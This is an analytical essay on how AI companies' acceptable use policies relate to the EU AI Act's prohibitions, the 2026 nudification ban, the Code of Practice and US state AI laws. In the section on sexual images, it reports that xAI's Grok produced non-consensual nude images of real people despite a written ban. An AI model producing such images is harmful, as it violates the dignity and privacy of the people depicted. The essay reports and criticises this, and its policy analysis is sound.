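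A company may copy a prohibition, rather than just tell customers to obey the law, partly because a single worldwide list is easier to manage than one for each country. A short list is also easier for customers to follow than pages of conditions. However, users outside the EU lose uses that their own legislatures allow.

Article 5 is much less likely to have drawn on company policies. Parliament proposed its four additions in June 2023, and ten months later only seven of the 30 developers Klyman studied restricted surveillance, so legislators had little on the subject to copy.

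### Sexual images without consent

Company rules against sexual content came well before the EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. OpenAI's rules for DALL·E 2, an image generator released in April 2022, banned all sexual images and prohibited users from uploading pictures of people without their consent. Anthropic's September 2023 policy banned all pornographic content, though Claude produced only text. Both bans applied even if the person depicted had consented, so neither policy needed a separate rule on consent to sexual images.

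OpenAI's current policy specifically prohibits "non-consensual intimate content", but rules against such content are older than generative AI companies' policies. Reddit and Twitter banned face-swapped pornography in February 2018. England and Wales had already made it an offence in 2015 to share a private sexual image without consent and with intent to cause distress. Virginia extended its own law to fabricated images in 2019.

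#### Grok and the limits of a written ban

xAI's policy of December 2024 forbade users to depict real people in a pornographic manner. Early in 2026 its chatbot Grok nevertheless produced nudes of people who had not consented. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the EU agreed to its ban after global outrage over these images.

xAI's policy held the user who typed the request responsible, but xAI's own system made the picture. Closing the user's account afterwards could not have prevented the image. Only a refusal by the model or a filter could have. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a written ban gives victims little protection when the product will do what the ban forbids. It is weaker evidence about how xAI treated users who broke the rule, because the harm would have occurred even if xAI had closed their accounts.

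xAI's August 2026 policy bans nudifying real people by name. By then the EU had published its own ban, and the company may have had that in mind. But after the scandal it had reason enough to spell out the rule, and "nudify" was already common in the press. The direction can't be settled from the wording.

#### How the ban became law

The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The Commission's proposal of November 19, 2025 did not include the ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council introduced it in its March 2026 negotiating position, and Parliament included an equivalent ban in its own. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* (2026) dates the Council's position to March 13.

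The two institutions reached a political agreement on May 7 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said in its press release on the vote, *AI Act*, that nudification apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal, which did not include it. The Grok images appeared between that proposal and the Council's position, which fits Brussels Signal's explanation.

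The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), contain the official reasons for the ban. They refer to the spread of these systems, sexual violence against women and the dignity of victims. They do not present any company's policy as a model.

#### What the new ban covers

The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both set different rules for providers and deployers.

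A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the material on purpose, so making it by accident is not a violation. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

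For a general image model, the outcome depends mostly on the safeguards. The ban differs most from an acceptable use policy in this respect. xAI could forbid users to make pornographic likenesses and still offer a tool that made them. Under the new rule, such a provider would have to show that its safeguards reliably prevent the images, and would have to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

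The ban is narrower than most company rules in other respects. If someone edits a photograph of a colleague to show her naked, the ban applies unless she has explicitly agreed. It does not apply to an edit that puts her in a bikini, because her intimate parts stay covered. If the original was already a nude, the ban does not cover brightening it, but does cover exposing more of her body. Cartoons are also exempt. Anthropic's 2023 policy made none of these distinctions because it banned all pornographic content.

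AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil society group, asked for several of these limits in April, after the Council and Parliament had taken their positions. It wanted the ban to exclude people who do not exist and to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards. It also worried that a broad ban would catch open-source developers who had taken reasonable precautions. The final text is close to these requests, and under its recitals regulators should consider how a provider releases a system, including whether it is released as open source. The requests came early enough to have influenced the text, but many others lobbied on the same points, and the similarity is no better evidence of influence by a campaign group than it would be of influence by a company.

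#### Earlier criminal laws

The prohibition on child sexual abuse material takes its definition directly from Directive 2011/93/EU, which is fifteen years older than the Omnibus and required member states to make such material a crime.

The other ban has a partial precedent in Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women. It requires member states to criminalize fabricating a sexually explicit image of someone and then making it public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive targets the person who distributes the image. The new ban also covers the company that supplies the tool, and it does not require publication or serious harm. Its definition of consent repeats the GDPR's conditions almost exactly, rather than drawing on the directive or any company policy.

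Company policies can forbid conduct that the AI Act and the 2024 directive do not, especially by private users. A man who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home and shows nobody isn't a deployer under the AI Act. He may not have committed the offence in the 2024 directive either, because he has not made the image public, although some countries' criminal laws go further. He would still have broken OpenAI's policy, but the most a company can normally do to punish him is close his account.

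The new ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and enforcement has barely begun. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. It is too early to judge the ban, but the operators built these sites for nudification, and written rules were never likely to stop them, whether the rules came from the EU or from AI companies.

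### The direction of each ban

For each banned practice, the table gives a date by which at least one developer's policy prohibited it, and the first EU text to ban or penalise it. Some developers may have prohibited these practices earlier.

| Prohibition | In a developer's policy by | First in an EU text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative techniques | June 2024 (Anthropic) | April 2021 draft | Reverse flow |
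| Exploiting vulnerability | 2022 (BigScience) | April 2021 draft | Reverse flow, almost certain |
| Social scoring | September 2023 (Anthropic) | June 2019 advice; April 2021 draft | Reverse flow for OpenAI; likely for Anthropic |
| Crime prediction | 2022 (BigScience) | June 2023 ban; high-risk use in April 2021 draft | Reverse flow for OpenAI; unclear for the others |
| Scraped face databases | October 2025 (OpenAI) | June 2023 | Reverse flow |
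| Emotion recognition | June 2024 (Anthropic) | June 2023 | Reverse flow, though Anthropic's ban was broader |
| Biometric categorisation | June 2024 (Anthropic) | June 2023 | Reverse flow, almost certain |
| Live biometric identification | October 2025 (OpenAI) | April 2021 draft | Reverse flow |
| Sexual images without consent | April 2022 (OpenAI, within a ban on all sexual images) | 2024 directive; March 2026 for AI systems | No migration shown; older criminal laws and the Grok scandal explain the ban |
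| Child sexual abuse material | September 2023 (Anthropic) | 2011 directive | Both follow older criminal law |

None of the ten passes the four-part test for migration. There is a stronger case that companies shaped the safeguards that the nudification ban requires. In its recitals, the European Union suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and imposing "usage restrictions". In 2024, Klyman had described developers doing several of these things to make their models comply with their own policies. OpenAI, for example, had removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests.

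Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the risk of them. As leading developers build better filters, a smaller provider may therefore have to do more to comply, even if the Act is not amended. An acceptable use policy can count as one of the safeguards, but a provider that relied on it alone would have trouble showing that it reliably prevents the images.

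## Laws that require or enforce a company's own rules

The EU's ban on nudification apps counts usage restrictions among the safeguards a provider can use, but leaves the provider to write them. Other laws similarly refer to a company's own document, and in each case the company decides most of what the document contains.

Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its model for hiring. A law could require the developer to disclose the ban, treat the ban as evidence of the product's intended use, or fine the developer for ignoring it. None of these laws would itself prohibit using AI for hiring, so the developer could end the ban by deleting it from its policy, without a legislative vote.

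### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's documentation duty is the simplest case. It took effect on August 2, 2025, according to *Article 53* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises them. The site's copy of Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include "the acceptable use policies applicable" and the model's release date and licence. Its copy of Annex XII lists the same item among the information that providers must give to firms that build the model into their own products.

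Drafts of the Act numbered these annexes IXa and IXb. Klyman points out that the Act doesn't require developers to enforce their policies or restrict any particular use. The Technology Innovation Institute, which bans 6 uses, could therefore satisfy this item as fully as Anthropic, which bans 69. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to keep the documentation, but not for banning only a few uses.

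The duty is still of some use to a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, because the firm needs to know what it must forbid its own customers to do. Klyman also warns that large customers may agree to restrictions in private contracts, so that regulators and the public think a model's use is unrestricted when it isn't. The AI Office can ask to see those private terms if they count as "applicable" policies, but the annexes leave that unclear. The public gains less, because neither annex requires publication. The voluntary commitments that American developers made to the White House in 2023 went further on this point, because the companies promised to report publicly their models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

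The Act exempts most free and open-source models from both documentation duties. Klyman notes that, by the usual definition, an open-source licence can't restrict use at all. A downloadable model with a list of banned uses, such as Llama, is not open source in that sense, which narrows the gap the exemption leaves.

### The 2022 draft that would have rewarded exclusions

An early draft of the Act would have given a company's use restrictions much more force. The Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, testing and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general-purpose system can do these tasks even if nobody designed it to, and in 2022 the EU had to decide whether this ability made it high-risk.

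EU member states discussed a French proposal on general-purpose AI systems on May 17, 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. By June 15, the French text contained an Article 4c, which would exempt providers from the new duties if they had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in their instructions or accompanying information. The exemption would not apply if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

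OpenAI responded in a seven-page white paper that quotes both provisions. OpenAI believed it already qualified for the exemption because it generally disallowed most uses the draft called high-risk. For example, it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might let a customer use the model to suggest text for a job advertisement.

OpenAI objected to the limit on misuse because a provider could keep the exemption by never looking for misuse. A provider that looked would find some, and would then have "sufficient reasons" to expect more and lose the exemption. OpenAI proposed replacing the limit with a requirement that providers periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The criticism of the drafting was fair, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, since the replacement would have let a company with known misuse keep its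 exemption as long as its countermeasures were reasonable.

The Council of the European Union (2022) kept the limit in its November text. An exclusion had to be made "in good faith" and did not count if the provider had reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to prevent more of it. OpenAI had wanted such measures to replace the limit, but the Council's text included both.

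#### Did OpenAI's policy shape the draft?

The exemption did not come from OpenAI's paper, which *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) dates to September 2022, three months after the French text. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in Brussels in June, but by then member states were already discussing the French proposal. Google and Microsoft also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that choose a high-risk use, so industry may have influenced the exemption. There is no record that it came from an acceptable use policy.

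OpenAI had more success on another point. It opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk for generating text that could pass as human, and Parliament's June 2023 version left the amendment out. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it to explain its approach and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

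In the job advertisement example, OpenAI was asking legislators to adopt a distinction from its own rules for customers. It wanted the high-risk category to cover systems that decide who gets a job, but not systems that help write the advertisement. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that a later exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Council's November text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

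This is closer to migration than anything in the Act's list of banned practices, since OpenAI had the rule first and proposed it to lawmakers in writing. But the wording doesn't match, and the idea has an older source in the GDPR, which has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing since 2018. Anyone familiar with the GDPR could have proposed an exception for systems that only assist. OpenAI's paper probably contributed to the exemption, but it's hard to say more than that.

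Leufer summarised the whole paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that companies boasted of their safety measures but rejected proposals to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI was, however, willing to have some of its practices written into the law as conditions for an exemption, rather than as duties for everyone.

### What survived in Article 25

The final Act dropped the general exemption. It places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the documentation duty, and providers can't avoid these by forbidding high-risk uses. Article 25(2) keeps a narrower version of the exemption.

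Suppose a software firm turns a general-purpose AI system into a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the firm comply by supplying technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

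The AI company owes none of this help if it has clearly ruled out converting its system into a high-risk one. A use restriction can therefore relieve the company that wrote it of a legal duty. The software firm would then have to prove that its tool was safe without help from the people who know the underlying system best.

The 2026 amendments made the exception more valuable by spelling out the help that a company otherwise owes. But Article 25(4) separately requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the system's provider needs, and the exception in paragraph 2 does not mention this duty. A developer that knowingly sells its model to the maker of a hiring tool would have trouble relying on a sentence in its terms to avoid that duty.

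### When a ban in the terms is not enough

A company may also want to show that its product is not high-risk. Under the Act, this depends largely on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain how to read these documents together. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

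Paragraph 12 of the draft covers general-purpose systems and mentions usage policies by name. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk. "Merely asserting" an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The restrictions must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials.

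DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, observes that developers often advertise their products for human resources, legal research and public sector decisions, and may be unable to disclaim high-risk status with a carve-out in their terms. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers to draft their promotional material as carefully as their contracts. It adds that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose, so a customer who breaks a genuine ban doesn't make the system high-risk for the company that wrote the ban.

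The draft also favours bans over conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic allow many high-stakes automated decisions as long as a person reviews them. That requirement may protect job applicants, but it does not exclude hiring from the product's intended purpose. SpaceXSI's policy bans high-stakes automated decisions, which would count in its favour if the rest of its materials were consistent with the ban. A company that wanted to stay out of the high-risk category would have a reason to replace conditions with a ban, even where the conditions were the better rule.

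Large model providers object that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, because such a model can attempt almost any task. abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, rejects this. He represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission. He argues that classification under the paragraph depends on how a provider presents and limits its system, not only on what the system can do. He says companies can already restrict dangerous abilities, since they train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs.

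He is right about the text, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. A request for bomb-making instructions usually reveals its purpose. A request to summarise forty CVs may come from a recruiter who will read them all or from one who will reject half of them based on the summary, and a filter can't distinguish the two because the wording is the same. A developer can ban the second use, stop advertising it and act on complaints, but it can't reliably block it. How much of this a regulator would expect is perhaps the main question the final guidelines need to settle. There is some time, because the duties for these high-risk uses do not apply until December 2, 2027.

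### The copyright clause in the Code of Practice

The EU tells companies what to put in their acceptable use policies in one case, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can use this voluntary set of commitments to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and the final version appeared on July 10, 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025).

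Under Measure 1.4 of the copyright chapter, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model" in their acceptable use policy, terms or equivalent documents. They also commit to technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that developers of open-source models don't have to add the prohibition. They only have to alert users in the accompanying documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, which leaves the open-source licence intact.

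If a company adds such a clause because of the Code, this is reverse flow. The clause changes little for users, since infringing copyright was already illegal, but it adds a contractual penalty. The developer can close an account without waiting for a rightsholder to sue. If a company's policy already banned infringement, the measure mainly makes the ban harder to remove.

The commitment binds only the companies that make it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still requires a company that does not make the commitment to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But that policy governs the company's own conduct, such as how it collects training data, and does not have to include rules for users.

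The Code's safety chapter applies the same method to safety frameworks. Developers of the most capable models commit to write one, and the Code sets out some of what it must contain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a framework must describe, for example, who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with such requirements. American states have since made safety frameworks enforceable by statute.

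### State laws that enforce safety frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website, and comply with it.

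Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition excludes harassment, fraud and most other subjects of acceptable use policies.

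A large developer can break the law in four main ways:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework
- failing to report a serious safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each, and only the state attorney general can sue.

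New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follows California's law closely and applies from January 1, 2027. Developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns the developer's safety framework.

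All three enforce safety frameworks, not acceptable use policies. In the earlier example of the virus, a developer that skips a test its framework requires breaks California's law even if no user asks about viruses. If the developer runs the test and adds the safeguards it promised, but a user still gets help with a virus, the user has broken the acceptable use policy, but the developer has not necessarily broken any rule. A developer that never closed an account for harassment would not violate SB 53.

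The one part of California's law that concerns use policies requires a developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. This resembles the EU's documentation duty, except that the report is public. The requirement doesn't oblige the developer to have any restrictions or to enforce them.

#### Who interprets the framework

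When a state enforces a company's document, the meaning of the document's wording becomes a legal question. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that its framework was ambiguously worded. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

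In an ordinary dispute over an acceptable use policy, the company's own interpretation usually prevails. Under SB 53, the attorney general can challenge the company's interpretation in court. This gives outsiders a way to enforce the company's rules that chatbot users don't have. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write vaguely, since a precise commitment is easier to break.

#### Could a law enforce a use policy in the same way?

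A legislature could apply this mechanism to acceptable use policies with very little new drafting. It would only have to require developers to comply with their published rules on use.

The EU already does something similar for online platforms. Article 14 of its Digital Services Act requires them to explain in their terms how they restrict what users may post, and to enforce those restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Platforms still choose most of their rules. A similar duty for AI developers would help the detective in the earlier example only a little, because he could demand that Anthropic consistently apply its ban on tracking people but couldn't demand that it drop the ban.

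In the United States, such a law would face a constitutional obstacle. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to speak about controversial subjects. A law that only required companies to publish their existing terms would be easier to defend. But requiring a chatbot's owner to explain how it defines misinformation, the most common target in Klyman's count, might well be struck down for the same reason.

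### Broken public promises

A company can also face legal action over a promise that no AI law required it to make. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it matters to their decisions. The states have similar laws.

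The FTC has long applied this rule to technology companies' privacy claims. In 2014 it settled with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear although recipients had simple ways to save them. No statute required Snapchat to offer disappearing messages, but the FTC could act against it for falsely claiming that it did.

Acceptable use policies fit this pattern imperfectly. A rule against fraud is an instruction to users, not a promise that none of them will commit it. Statements about enforcement are riskier for the company. Google, for example, says it combines automated detection with human review. If a company said this but had no reviewers, the FTC could argue that it had deceived people who relied on the service being supervised. But much of the language in these policies is carefully optional. Anthropic says it "may" warn a user or close an account, which reserves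 the right to act without promising to do so.

Consumer-protection remedies are also often weak, and are better at stopping a company from repeating a false claim than at penalizing it for the first one. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company and can seek civil penalties only if the company later violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for violating a 2012 order.

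### Can a company escape by promising less?

One objection to all these laws is that they punish companies that break their commitments but not companies that never made any. A careful company with many commitments therefore has more ways to break the law than a careless company with few. How far this is true depends on the minimum requirements each law sets.

| Rule | What the company must include | What it can leave out |
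|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Whatever use policies apply to the model | Any particular ban |
| AI Act, Article 25(2) | A clear statement against high-risk conversion, if it wants the exception | The statement, if it is willing to help the new provider |
| Code of Practice, copyright measure | A ban on infringing uses, or a notice for open-source models | Every other ban, or the whole measure by not signing |
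| SB 53 | Its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security | Any particular threshold or safeguard |
| RAISE Act as amended | Much the same subjects as SB 53 | Any particular threshold or safeguard |
| Consumer-protection law | Nothing | Any promise it doesn't want to make |

The objection is strongest against consumer-protection law and the EU's annexes, but it fails for Article 25(2), under which a company gains by forbidding more uses. A developer that says nothing about high-risk uses has to help whoever builds a hiring tool on its system, and its own product may be high-risk under the draft guidelines.

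SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework and to cover certain subjects in it, including awkward ones such as the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer decides much of what it says. It can set a high threshold for danger, or describe its safeguards so loosely that almost any conduct would comply. It can also change the framework without anyone's permission, though if the change is material it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

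Anthropic made such a change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. There is no good evidence that the law caused it either, since Anthropic gave other reasons, including that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The public still learned of the change at once, and journalists and rival companies could compare the two versions.

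The small penalties also limit the incentive to promise less. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. A company that cares about its reputation with customers, employees and other regulators may lose more by publishing an embarrassingly weak framework than by breaching a strong one.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could not have avoided this ban by rewriting their own safety documents, but the amended act no longer contains it.

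## State bans on particular uses of AI

SB 53 leaves developers to write most of their own rules, but other state laws directly prohibit or restrict particular uses of AI. Many of these laws cover subjects that company policies already covered. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* reports that lawmakers in 30 states were considering more than 60 bills on chatbots alone in early 2026. The laws that overlap most with company policies concern professional advice, children's use of chatbots, and, in Texas, a range of harmful uses.

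### Professional advice

OpenAI restricted professional advice before any state passed a law on AI therapy. By January 2024 it required businesses that built on its models to have a qualified person review any tailored legal, medical or financial advice. Its October 2025 policy barred users from providing "tailored advice that requires a license" without involving a licensed professional. The rule restricted only what people did with the model. When some readers thought ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

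Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in the summer of 2025. Illinois's HB 1806 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* lists exemptions for religious counselling, peer support and educational resources. Therapists may use AI for supporting tasks such as preparing client records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Nevada's AB 406 prohibits AI companies from claiming that a system can provide professional mental health care, and from supplying a system specifically designed to provide it. It also bars public schools from using AI to do a school counsellor's job.

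California's AB 489 restricts the job titles that AI systems can use. The state already punished people who falsely implied that they held a health care licence, and AB 489 lets regulators enforce that rule against developers and deployers of AI systems that make such claims. Maine had also enacted a law on AI in therapy by the end of April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

These laws change who has to follow the rules. Suppose a start-up builds a counselling app on an OpenAI model and sells it to people with anxiety. Under OpenAI's October 2025 policy, the start-up must involve a licensed professional, and it mainly risks losing access to the model if it doesn't. Illinois can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, and a therapist who lets the app counsel her patients in her place also breaks the law. Nevada can fine the company up to $15,000. A patient who uses the app for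 counselling breaks neither state's law.

Nevada's ban on supplying AI therapy systems probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people talk to ChatGPT about their mental health, but OpenAI did not design it specifically for therapy. Nevada's ban on false claims would apply if OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a therapist.

#### Licensing law as the common source

The therapy laws meet the timing part of the test for migration, since OpenAI's rule came first, but the evidence on the other parts is weak. The laws and the rule have little in common beyond the idea of a licensed professional, and the documented supporters of the bills were mostly professional bodies. For example, the social workers' association in Illinois backed HB 1806, and the California Medical Association backed AB 489.

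Licensing law also explains both sets of rules. In 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to license doctors, and OpenAI's phrase about advice "that requires a license" has no meaning without such laws. Illinois exempts religious counselling, as older laws on counsellors commonly do, but OpenAI's policy has no such exemption. The agency that licenses therapists also enforces HB 1806. None of these new laws covers legal advice, but states already restrict the practice of law without a licence.

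One clause in the Illinois law, which bars therapists from using AI to detect a client's emotions or mental state, is harder to trace to licensing. Anthropic and the EU had both restricted emotion recognition earlier, but the clause shares no distinctive wording with either rule, and the EU rule has an exception for medical uses. The clause's origin is therefore unclear.

California's AB 3030, from 2024, is similar in structure to company rules. Health facilities that use generative AI to send patients health information must disclose this, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message. Anthropic's policy on high-stakes decisions requires both review and disclosure. Because these remedies are so common, the similarity is weak evidence that the law drew on company policies.

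Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots takes another approach. It gives a supplier a defence against legal claims if the supplier keeps proper documentation and writes a detailed policy on its safeguards. This is legal reference, because the state rewards the company for having a document that the company writes itself.

### Chatbots and children

Before 2025, company rules on children were mostly age limits and bans on content. OpenAI required users to be at least 13, and Anthropic at least 18. Both prohibited sexual content about minors and content that encouraged self-harm. Such bans make sense against a user who spreads harmful material, but they do little for a teenager who tells a chatbot that he is thinking of suicide, because closing his account would not help him.

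California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, places duties on companies that operate companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis line. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

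These duties probably did not come from a company policy. ChatGPT was already referring people to crisis lines before SB 243, but so were older services, and Google had shown a suicide hotline above relevant search results since 2010. New York also enacted a rule in 2025 that forbids companies to offer AI companions without a protocol for suicidal users. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, seven months after SB 243 was introduced, and may have been anticipating the bill.

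#### Two rival ballot measures

Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for children, wanted a stricter law. Its bill, AB 1064, would have kept chatbots away from children unless companies showed that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm. CalMatters (2025) reported that the group had stopped supporting SB 243 after amendments that child safety advocates thought conceded too much to the industry. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

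Common Sense also proposed a ballot measure in California, where anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters. The measure would have banned certain AI products for children, let private individuals sue for money, and required schools to ban internet-enabled devices during lessons, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025).

On December 5, 2025, a lawyer acting for OpenAI filed a competing measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025). It copied California's SB 243 almost word for word. For example, both texts use the same sentence to require a notice if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it human. The company took its text from the law, the reverse of company policy language moving into law.

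OpenAI's measure would have changed little on the day it passed, since SB 243 already imposed the same duties, but its general provisions mattered more. If voters approved both measures and OpenAI's got more votes, the Common Sense measure would be void. The legislature could then amend OpenAI's measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes, whereas an ordinary majority could strengthen SB 243. This is a form of lock-in, in which a rule becomes hard to change even when the public would now choose another. The two-thirds clause was still looser than California's default, under which the legislature needs voters' approval to change a law they passed.

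#### The joint proposal of January 2026

The two sides merged their measures on January 9, 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the joint text and had OpenAI's full support. Formally, though, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) was an amendment to OpenAI's measure. It kept the two-thirds clause and dropped the ban on certain products. The text amends an ordinary statute, although CalMatters (2026) described it as a constitutional amendment. It therefore needed 546,651 valid signatures, the number in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*.

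OpenAI was writing its own rules for teenagers in the same months. It announced parental controls in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on December 18, sets out principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. The table compares OpenAI's rules and features, as the company and California's legislature have described them, with the joint measure and the June 2026 version of SB 1119, the bill that followed the measure.

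| Subject | OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Joint measure | SB 1119, June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown age | Treats the user as under 18 | Protective settings by default | Relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device |
| Romantic role play | Prohibited | Restricted if sexually explicit or if it materially interferes with real relationships | No separate rule; obscene material banned |
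| Claims to be human or sentient | Prohibited | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Company must prevent them |
| Alerts to parents | If accounts are linked and the teenager is in acute distress | If accounts are linked and there is a material risk of severe harm | If accounts are linked, within 12 hours |
| Memory of past conversations | Parents can turn it off | Parents can control it | Off unless a parent consents |
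| Time limits | Break reminders | Parents can set limits | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |

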